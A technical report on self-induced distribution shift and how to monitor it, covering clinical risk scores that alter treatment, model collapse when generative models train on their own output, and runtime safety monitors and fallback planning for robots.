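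To choose the size of the group, they minimise the total cost

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the total number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n held-out patients. Holding out more patients gives the rest a better score but leaves more people without one.

The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the held-out set is about 10,300, or 2.6%. The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 30 additional cases among the held-out women. That is probably an overestimate, because the formula multiplies treated women's risk by 0.37, whereas the trial the paper cites found that aspirin reduced risk to about 63% of its untreated level.

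The ethical argument for withholding the score from some patients is that refitting the model without such a held-out group can give everyone a worse score. Under the paper's assumptions, the total loss from never updating, or from refitting on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With held-out groups of the right size and frequent enough updates, it grows only as N^(2/3). The researchers accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable. They consider it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay. The method can also fail if doctors learn which patients the score would flag and treat held-out patients accordingly.

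### Modelling outcomes under each treatment

A model can instead predict what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. In the earlier example, it would predict 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without for a patient with a fast-growing tumour. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would predict 70% with radiotherapy and 68% without. The centre could then give radiotherapy to the patients who gain most from it, rather than to those with the best prognosis.

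Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. Models built from ordinary records depend on the assumption that the data include every important factor affecting both treatment and outcome. The cancer centre's old records would not be enough, because the centre had treated everyone and so had no data on survival without radiotherapy. Adding treatment as another input can make matters worse. Ansari and colleagues note that treatment then often appears to raise risk, presumably because doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients.

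Ansari and colleagues use the treatment's effect to correct the monitoring figures instead. In the septic shock example, treatment reduced the risk among patients with alerts by 30 percentage points. Adding those points back to the observed 20% gives the original figure of 50% correct alerts. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. A hospital that estimated the reduction at 40 points would calculate that 60% of alerts were correct, and could overlook a real decline. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient.

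Ansari and colleagues report that one CUSUM procedure designed for prediction models that change treatment became less effective in simulations as clinicians trusted the model more. A likely reason is that fewer high-risk patients then go untreated.

### What regulators ask hospitals to monitor

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency as it stood in 2025. Both agencies call for monitoring after deployment, but focus mainly on predictive performance. The cancer centre's recalibrated model would look better than the original by that standard, because it has a higher AUC and its predictions match the observed outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that regulators may in some cases need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well.

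Records of how a model affected care would also help. Vaid's team recommended that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected, and that government agencies issue guidelines for this tracking. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that such records could fully separate a prediction's influence from a doctor's own judgement. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publishing prediction models, does not require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

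## Models retrained on their own output

When a hospital refits a risk score, the new score learns from patients whose treatment the old one influenced. Generative models, which produce text or images resembling their training data, can influence their successors more directly, because the successors may train on that output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. Models first lose information about rare cases, and later produce data that bear little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety.

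The inputs here are training sets, and the obvious moving baseline for each training set is the one before it.

### Repeated fitting of a normal distribution

One simple case starts with M numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each round fits a normal distribution to the current numbers by maximum likelihood, using their average as the mean and their average squared deviation from it as the variance. It then draws M new numbers from the fitted distribution to replace the old ones.

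The new numbers vary around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the mean of the distribution they came from. Their measured variance is therefore slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. The same thing happens in every generation, so after t generations

E[s_t²] = (1 − 1/M)^t s_0²

where s_0² is the variance of the original numbers. With M = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

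A typical run loses more than that. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give the exact distribution of a single step for a slightly different variance formula. For maximum likelihood, it becomes

s_{t+1}² = s_t² × χ²_{M−1} / M

where χ²_{M−1} is a random number distributed like the sum of M − 1 squared standard normal values. With M = 100, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.14. A fall of 14% followed by a rise of 14% leaves only 98% of the variance, so the random factors themselves pull most runs down, while a few runs with large variances keep the average up. By an original calculation from this formula, the median variance after 100 generations is about 13% of the original. The middle 90% of runs range from about 1% to about 140%.

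Correcting the bias does not prevent the collapse. Suresh and colleagues divide by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant, but they prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The same calculation gives a median variance of about 36% of the original after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise warns that average error may not reveal the collapse.

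### Why a test between neighbours raises so few alarms

Suppose an operator compares the variance of each new dataset with that of the previous one, using a two-sided F test at the 5% level. With 100 numbers in each dataset, the test raises an alarm if the ratio of the variances is above 1.49 or below 0.67.

Those limits are correct for two independent samples from an unchanged population, where both sampling errors contribute to the difference. Here, the new numbers are drawn from a distribution fitted to the old ones, so both datasets contain the old sampling error and differ only by the new one. The logarithm of the ratio therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with the 0.20 on which the limits are based.

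The collapsing series would trigger an alarm in about 0.7% of comparisons, according to an original calculation from the chi-squared distribution. Over 100 generations, that averages 0.7 alarms, compared with five for a healthy series. An unusually low number of alarms would be a weak sign of collapse, and it would take many generations to notice.

Comparing each dataset with the original data (generation zero) gives a very different result. The figures in this table were also calculated for this report, using M = 100 and normal approximations for the medians and the last column.

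| Generation | Expected variance | Median variance | Chance of an alarm against the previous generation | Chance of an alarm against generation zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 50 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 81% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.7% | 92% |

As in the worked example of steady drift, an anchored comparison measures the accumulated change. The last column gives the chance that a single test at that generation raises an alarm, so an operator who tests every generation is more likely to have had one by then.

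Larger datasets do not help a test that compares neighbouring generations detect the shift. They make the change between generations smaller and the test more precise by the same proportion, so the alarm rate stays near 0.6%. They do slow the collapse, and with a million numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 0.01% in 100 generations.

The test misses the change because each step is no larger than ordinary sampling error. Suppose instead that a flaw in how a model generates data removes 1% of the variance each generation, whatever the size of the dataset. With 10,000 numbers, neighbouring datasets differ by half a standard error, and the test will usually miss the difference. With a million, they differ by five standard errors, and the test will almost certainly detect it in the first generation.

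### The loss of rare cases

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error that can build up over generations. The first is the finite sample, which may by chance contain no examples of a rare event. The second is that the model may be too simple to represent the data, and the third is that its training method may fit it to the data badly. More data removes the first source of error but not the other two.

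Sampling alone can eliminate rare words in a simple model that reproduces each word at its observed frequency. Once a word is missing from one generation's sample, the model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. By Suresh and colleagues' formulas, a word that appeared once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with about 82% for a word that appeared ten times. As with the lost user types in the news service, comparing neighbouring generations can detect a loss only when it happens.

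Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model write a 64-token continuation of each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real test text, where a lower score means better prediction. The model fine-tuned on real data scored 34.

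When later generations used no original data, their scores worsened by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, the researchers added a random 10% of the original data to each generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained those models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so retaining data may not explain the whole difference.

Later generations of the model produced more sequences that the original model was likely to produce, but also more strange ones that it would almost never have produced. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about English church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

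Some of the lost variety probably came from the team's use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it tends to leave out unusual ones. A later experiment supports this explanation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that error rose faster when they sampled at a low temperature, which also favours likely text.

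### Replacing data and accumulating data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly asked what happens when each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, and they then trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

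The error on test stories rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but stayed the same or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also gave later models more training data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a purely synthetic set that grew each generation. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that both the original stories and the amount of data mattered. TinyStories is itself the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the first dataset rather than the value of keeping human writing.

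The researchers explain the difference with a series of linear regressions, each fitted to outputs generated by earlier fits. Let E₁ be the first model's error, beyond the noise that no model can predict. After n generations, the expected errors are:

- Replacement: E₁ × n
- Accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the full amount of new noise to the squared error. When data accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much. The total error therefore stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's squared error, E₁, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times E₁ with replacement but only about 1.63 times E₁ with accumulation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) restates this bound.

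A bounded error can still involve some loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyse a normal distribution that is repeatedly refitted as new data are added to the old. They prove that its expected variance never falls below (1 − 2/n) times the true variance, where n is the number of original data points, even if all later data are synthetic. With 100 original points, the expected variance stays at 98% or more of the true variance. If new data replace the old instead, it falls towards zero.

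But if all later data are synthetic, the fitted distribution does not converge to the true one, because early errors remain in the data. Turgeman and Tirer show that any fixed share of new real data in each batch, however small, eventually corrects these errors, even if the training process cannot tell real data from synthetic. The correction is slow when most of each batch is synthetic. By a rough calculation from their setup, with 10% real data in each batch, the number of generations must grow about 100,000-fold to reduce the squared error in the mean to a tenth.

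Real data also help when each generation replaces the last. A calculation for this report shows that if ten of the 100 numbers in each generation come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the true value. With just one, it settles at about 66%. This fits a result from *Physical Review Letters*, reported in Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*. Yasser Roudi of King's College London and colleagues found that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse in exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the normal distribution. But even when complete collapse is prevented, a third of the variance can still disappear.

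### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the later disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 publications and finds eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. It describes an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

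*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. Synthetic data can make a model worse than the one trained on real data without making each generation worse than the last, so this result need not contradict the π²/6 bound. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

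Researchers still disagree about when accumulation is safe. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as harmful in some settings and beneficial in others when developers use it carefully. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the generated distribution stayed stable when 90% of each generation's data were new and real.

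Schaeffer and colleagues call full replacement highly unrealistic for large language models, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model and the leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of human text. They expect models trained on accumulated data to avoid a catastrophic rise in error. They still expect some rare cases to disappear, but say nobody knows how many or how quickly. Live Science reports that collapse has not occurred in a deployed system.

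Counts of web pages also suggest that full replacement is a long way off, although synthetic text is already common. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk* cites a 2025 study in which the marketing software company Ahrefs classed 2.5% of 900,000 English-language pages as purely AI-generated and 71.7% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a second-hand source, reports that Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch. These figures are uncertain because, as Turgeman and Tirer point out, nobody can yet detect generated content reliably.

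Replacing the original data with model output is more plausible in smaller systems. A team that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its latest outputs comes close to the original experiment. Microsoft's guidance describes retraining on data from a fixed recent period as typical industry practice, and this has a similar effect if a model wrote most of that data. A small team may also have much less data than a large laboratory, so its sampling errors would be larger.

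### Original data as a baseline and a brake

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how a monitor's readings can be misleading while a language model declines. Zhang repeatedly trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own output, tracking perplexity on validation text and the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples. Entropy is low when the model concentrates its predictions on a few options.

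| Generation | Validation perplexity | Entropy on the fixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 |

Perplexity improved for two generations and was still better than at the start in the third, but entropy fell from the first generation onward. Zhang also argues that the models' internal representations change less from one generation to the next as the collapse develops. If so, a monitor that looks for large changes between consecutive generations would detect fewer of them over time.

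Entropy gives an earlier signal, but turning it into an alarm is harder. Zhang defines early collapse as a fall in entropy to below half its starting value. An alarm set at that threshold would have been late for GPT-2, which reached it only in generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from the previous generation. The alarm would arguably have been false in another run, which used 10% real data. Entropy also fell below half in that run, but it then recovered, and perplexity never rose above 34.

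*SIGMA* (2026) also keeps its evaluation procedure fixed across generations, so that a measured change reflects the model and not the test. Retained original data can provide a fixed reference for detecting a shift, and unlike most anchored baselines, they can also slow it down, because an operator can train on them.

Zhang's experiments suggest that the second use matters more. He built a controller that reduced the model's exposure to synthetic data when entropy fell, and it prevented collapse in all five runs on TinyStories. But a fixed limit on synthetic data, set to the controller's average of 27%, also prevented collapse in all five and gave slightly better perplexity. Zhang points out that an operator would not know the right limit beforehand. However, a cautious limit does not depend on an alarm.

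An operator with more original data and computing time can wait longer before repairing a model. In one TinyStories run, Zhang tried to repair models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8. With 0.5% real data and a short training run, perplexity was 64 for the model from generation 2 but 124 for the one from generation 8. With 10% real data and four times as many training steps, all four models reached between 37 and 41. An operator who has kept the whole original dataset can discard the damaged models and start again.

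The original distribution may be impossible to recover without an archive. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the collapse studies it reviews offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend keeping access to the original data and continuing to collect data not generated by language models. New data are needed because an old archive lacks recent events and vocabulary.

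An operator who uses an archive both to train a model and to test it should keep part of the archive out of training. A model can learn to reproduce the documents it trains on, so it may still perform well on them while losing similar cases elsewhere. The held-out part also has to contain enough rare cases to measure their loss. If a kind of case occurs once in 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one on average.

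## Robots: whether the alarm comes while recovery is still possible

A robot that has driven off a runway cannot undo the damage, whereas a developer who has kept the original data can discard a collapsed language model and start again. The robot's failure may also take only a few seconds. Robots change their own inputs more directly than a recommender or a risk score does, because every movement changes the next camera image.

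*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes how a change in a robot's own behavior can undermine careful testing. Suppose engineers test a robot's obstacle detector on the views along its usual routes and use the results to correct it. The corrected detector reports different obstacles, so the robot takes different routes and sees the furniture from new angles. The test results no longer apply to these new views. The paper calls this closed-loop distribution shift, which is a form of self-induced shift.

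### How small errors compound

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem for systems that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert's demonstrations covered. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it then makes a mistake at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes over T steps then grows with εT² instead of εT.

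With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a robot whose mistakes had no further effects would average 0.1 mistakes per run. In the worst case the average is about 4.9, and doubling the run to 200 steps raises it to about 19. A robot that can steer back after a mistake does much better. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in which the learner takes control and the expert labels the situations it reaches, so the training data include the consequences of the learner's own mistakes.

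A small steering error leaves each camera image almost identical to the one before, so compounding errors can produce the kind of slow shift that a moving baseline hides.

### The timing condition

An alarm helps only if

D + R < L

Here D is the detection delay, R is the time between the alarm and the start of the response, and L is the time from the start of the change to the last recoverable state. R excludes the time the response itself takes, such as braking time, because L already accounts for it.

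Suppose a warehouse vehicle is travelling at 4 metres per second when its camera system stops recognising obstacles, 12 metres from a shelf. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is 4 metres, from the formula v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The last recoverable state is therefore 4 metres from the shelf, and the vehicle reaches it after 2 seconds. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the alarm must come within 1.5 seconds. At ten images per second, the monitor must detect the failure within 15 images.

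| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to last recoverable state | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 5.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 4 m/s | 4 m | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 6 m/s | 9 m | 0.5 s | None |

A monitor that is fast enough at 4 metres per second can be too slow at 6, so an operator who can't make the monitor faster can reduce the vehicle's speed. The anchored CUSUM in the worked example of steady drift raised its alarm only 4% of the way to the danger point, but it took 214 items to do so, or 21 seconds at this image rate.

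The inevitable collision set is the set of states from which no action can prevent a crash. Here, it contains every state in which the vehicle is closer to the shelf than its stopping distance. Dixit and colleagues use a planner that avoids entering this set. A planner can do so only if the vehicle has detected the obstacle or treats the space its sensors can't observe as unsafe.

### Keeping a fallback plan available

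A designer can also control the robot so that a safe way out always exists. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, do this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

1. The controller estimates the robot's state from camera images and plans its normal task.
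2. It also computes a fallback plan that uses only measurements that remain reliable when the camera system fails, such as speed. This plan must end in a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. A recovery set contains states in which the robot can stay safe without the camera system, such as a drone standing on the ground.
3. The two plans must begin with the same action, and the robot carries it out.
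4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the controller plans again.

The designer chooses a set of errors to tolerate in the camera-based estimate. The fallback plan has to work for every error in that set and for every disturbance, such as wind, within stated limits. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then stays within its safety limits if the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first error outside the tolerated set. If the alarm comes even one step late, the guarantee no longer holds, although the robot may still survive.

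A slow drift in the camera's errors therefore needs no alarm while the errors remain tolerable, because the controller already allows for them. The set of tolerated errors stays fixed regardless of recent errors. Making it larger would trigger the fallback less often but make the robot more cautious in normal operation.

One simulation shows why planning the fallback beforehand matters, since even an immediate alarm cannot help a robot that can no longer recover. A drone had to cross a busy road, and it could land safely on either side if its vision failed. The fallback-safe controller slowed down before the road and made sure it could still land on the near side until it had found a plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller began to plan a fallback only after vision had failed, using the last good position estimate, and it had to land on the road.

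The researchers tested the monitor itself on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and its 40,000 training images all came from clear mornings. The tolerated errors were 1.3 metres in sideways position and 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. In 20 runs without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates got worse immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

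The monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear mornings, so its baseline was anchored. Sinha and colleagues set its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to limit how often a new one will be misjudged. They recorded the anomaly score at the first intolerable error in each calibration run that contained one, then chose a threshold that would miss at most a set share of such errors. A 5% limit requires at least 20 examples of these errors.

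The system was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed within every limit tested, and false alarms were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft was never observed leaving the runway. More than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would otherwise have ended in failure, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

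The guarantee depends on the calibration runs resembling the real ones. It weakens by up to the total variation distance between the distributions of conditions at the first fault in calibration and in deployment. The simulated rain was drift from outside the robot, so the experiment does not test a robot that gradually worsens its own view. Once the fallback starts, this version of the method cannot return to normal operation.

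### Familiar inputs with unfamiliar consequences

A detector can also be accurate about the current input and still raise its alarm too late. Suppose a delivery robot that learned to drive on ordinary pavements enters an alley too narrow to turn or reverse in. The first few metres look like any pavement, but the alley ends in a building site. The entrance is the last place where the robot can recover, and the input there is familiar. A detector that raises an alarm at the building site is correct, but no choice of baseline would have made it raise one at the entrance, because the view there was normal.

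Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this by scoring an action by what it leads to as well as by how familiar it is now. They start from P(s, a), the density of the training data at state s and action a. A function f gives the next state, f(s, a). A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions:

- For every s and a, some next action a′ exists such that G(f(s, a), a′) is no higher than G(s, a).
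- G(s, a) is never lower than −log P(s, a).

The first condition comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can remain stable. It means the robot can always continue without raising G. The second condition makes G at least as high as the unfamiliarity of the current state and action. Together they give the main result, that a robot starting with G at or below −log c can continue forever without entering a state and action whose density is below c.

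Many functions meet these conditions, and the least restrictive one is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t of −log P(s_t, a_t)]

This formula rates each possible continuation by its least familiar moment, then selects the continuation for which that moment is most familiar. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. They assume that each column shows the best continuation after its first action and that nothing less familiar follows.

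| | Enter the alley | Stay on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability one step later | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability two steps later | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| G, using natural logarithms | 6.9 | 2.3 |

If the operator wants to stay above a probability of 0.05, an ordinary density check allows both the alley and the pavement, and rates the alley as more familiar. The corresponding limit on G is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, which allows only the pavement.

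Planning further ahead with an ordinary density check does not solve the problem in general. Kang and colleagues prove that, for any planning horizon of H steps, there is a case in which the check leads the robot, at step H + 1, to a state where every action is almost unknown. This holds even if the planner knows the training distribution and how the robot moves perfectly. In the same case, a constraint on G keeps the available probability at least 1/(2(H + 1)).

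How the engineers collected the training data also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a system spirals away from its starting point unless a controller pulls it back. The system can remain in only a small part of the familiar region if the data come from random actions centred on doing nothing, but in most of it if they come from a controller that stabilises the system.

A robot has to learn G from a limited set of recorded movements, so G will contain errors. The learning method also often uses a discount factor γ, which gives less weight to the distant future and weakens the guarantee over time. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed minimum probability of 5% falls to about 0.03% after 100 steps, even without estimation errors (our calculation from the paper's bound).

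In experiments with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the robot fell over when the limit on G was loose and reached its goal when the limit was moderate. A strict limit made it stand still, which kept its inputs familiar but did not complete the task. The researchers had no objective measure of whether a whole run had stayed within the training distribution, so they used the failure rate instead, which assumes that shift and failure occur together.

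### Recovery estimates learned from images

Since then, several research groups have estimated directly from camera images which states a robot can recover from. They use a world model, a learned simulator that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a model to look for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as those involving liquids. Its safety filter has a value function, which estimates how close the robot is to an inevitable failure, and a policy that steers the robot away from it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new kind of failure with an image while the robot is operating.

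These filters estimate the distance to the last recoverable state, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the world model simulated a robot entering an unfamiliar region near a failure, then predicted that the robot would jump to a safe position, which is physically impossible. A filter that learned from such predictions would overestimate safety and might fail to prevent even known hazards. A robot therefore needs to estimate both whether it can recover and whether the situation is familiar enough for that estimate to be reliable.

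Compression can also remove the information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that many real states can share one latent state. If some are safe and others are not, no threshold can separate them, so the filter must either block safe actions or allow dangerous ones. The paper measures how much unnecessary caution this causes in three filter designs.

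### More shift and fewer collisions

Dixit and colleagues measured shift and collisions separately. They simulated a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs, with a pretrained detector that drew boxes around the obstacles. They used two calibration methods to set how much to enlarge the boxes, both based on 400 other rooms and a 15% limit on missed obstacles. The averaged method pooled errors across all rooms and positions, and enlarged the boxes by about 5 centimetres. The other method, Perceive With Confidence (PwC), required the boxes to cover the obstacles from every sampled position in a room, which meant enlarging them by about 75 centimetres.

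The researchers then changed one setting in the route planner, giving ten times as much weight to the remaining distance. They measured shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the positions the robot visited and those used for calibration.

| Method | Weight on distance to go | Measured shift | Runs with a missed obstacle | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
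| Averaged | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| PwC | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| PwC | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

With the averaged method, the higher weight increased both the shift and the missed obstacles, but collisions fell from 14% to 2%. The fall in collisions is the more reliable result. If each row covers 100 rooms, as the paper's description implies, the fall is about three standard errors, while the rise in missed obstacles is only about 1.4. The paper does not explain why collisions fell. A missed chair causes a collision only if the robot's route goes through it, so the new routes may have avoided more of the missed chairs.

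Two other results support this point. PwC with the higher weight had almost the same measured shift as the averaged method with the lower weight (2.04 against 2.09), but it had no collisions and far fewer missed obstacles. An alarm based on the size of the shift would have treated these two robots alike. It would also have rated the averaged method as more dangerous after the change in weight, even though that method was then colliding less.

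PwC makes such an alarm less necessary. Its calibration covers every sampled position in a room, so it remains valid when the robot changes its route. On a real robot in 30 furnished rooms, PwC avoided collisions in 90% of trials, while the averaged method missed an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. PwC protects against shift that the robot causes by moving, but not against rooms unlike those used for calibration, and it assumes that obstacles stay still.

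### Monitoring safety or monitoring inputs

If shift and harm can move in opposite directions, an operator might prefer to monitor harm. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) argues for this because distribution shift does not always cause failure and needless alarms cause problems. In hospitals, overcautious monitors have led staff to stop responding to alarms. A robot that stops acting whenever its inputs look unusual can also be in trouble if nobody is there to take over.

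They recommend monitoring a safety property directly and describe a system that does this for simulated self-driving cars. It predicts the car's path and calculates the margin by which the path would satisfy or break a safety rule. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 1 metre from every obstacle, and the system predicts a closest approach of 1.8 metres. The margin is 0.8 metres. If the prediction could be wrong by 1 metre, the margin could be as low as −0.2 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm. The predictor keeps learning from new data, but the required distance stays fixed, so the monitor can adapt without redefining what is dangerous.

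Lin and Lee acknowledge that such a monitor must work well under distribution shift. Theirs widens or narrows its error margin based on recent errors, and they report that it caught most violations in time. But guarantees for such methods normally apply to the average over a long run, so they offer limited protection against a single fatal error.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) argues for monitoring inputs, using the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it falls out. A monitor that tracks task success records no decline before the failure. Good engineering makes this kind of failure without warning more likely, because well-engineered systems compensate for small errors, which can then build up unnoticed until the system can no longer compensate.

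The detector sets aside some of the original data. After each episode, such as one landing or one docking, it pairs a new image with an original one, and a neural network guesses which is newer. Without a shift, the network can only be right half the time on average. A score starts at 1, rises by about 46% after each correct guess and falls by about 46% after each wrong one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100, which happens in at most 1% of deployments without a shift.

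The detector continually retrains the network on new data, but every test compares a new image with an original one. Under the detector's scoring rule, we calculate that even a network that is always right needs 13 episodes to raise an alarm. One that is right 70% of the time typically needs about 58. If a network is right less than 62% of the time, the score tends to shrink, so the detector will probably miss the shift.

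In a simulated change from day to night on a runway, the alarm came after 14 episodes on average. An earlier method took 161 and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. Another test used a floating robot that practised docking with a visual target. In real use, each docking could chip some paint off the target, so the robot would slowly damage the image it relies on. The test imitated this self-induced shift by adding a white strip to the target after every episode. The alarm came at episode 21, nine episodes before the robot failed.

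That would leave operators about nine dockings in which to repaint the target, so the alarm met the timing condition. The two earlier methods gave no alarm before the failure. However, this was a single sequence, and the researchers added the strips whether or not the robot touched the target. Faster damage would also leave less time, because the 13-episode minimum would stay the same. Luo and colleagues say their method is not meant to trigger emergency action within an episode and works best when change is gradual compared with the number of robots in use. A large fleet can collect the necessary episodes much sooner than a single robot.

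The disagreement is partly about timescale. Lin and Lee's monitor checks for a violation in the near future, when a car may need to brake, while Luo and colleagues look for wear over many episodes, when a technician can still make a repair. A false alarm that leads to an inspection is usually less disruptive than one that stops a car in traffic, so an operator can tolerate more of them. The loosening bolt is a good argument against relying on task success alone, but a weaker one against monitoring safety margins. If engineers can measure the bolt's tightness, they can monitor it directly and set the limit by the force the bolt needs to withstand, so input monitoring is most useful for failures whose margins nobody knows how to measure.

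### Warning signals inside a robot model

Robots increasingly rely on one large model that turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. A safety margin is harder to identify with these models, so researchers have looked for warning signs in their internal activity. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model of this type with 7 billion parameters, and notes that a robot may pass the point of recovery before its actions look obviously wrong.

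The researchers ran the model on five simulated handling tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then fitted a simple classifier to the activity in one of the model's layers to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed attempts, the classifier scored a step from the last 15 before the failure higher than an earlier step 97.2% of the time. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, did no better than chance.

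This result does not show that the classifier gives usable warnings. At the chosen threshold, it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt with unaltered images. The researchers had set the threshold on those same attempts, so this figure is not an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. They also fitted and tested the classifier on attempts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar situations. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the 97.2% fell to 68.9%.

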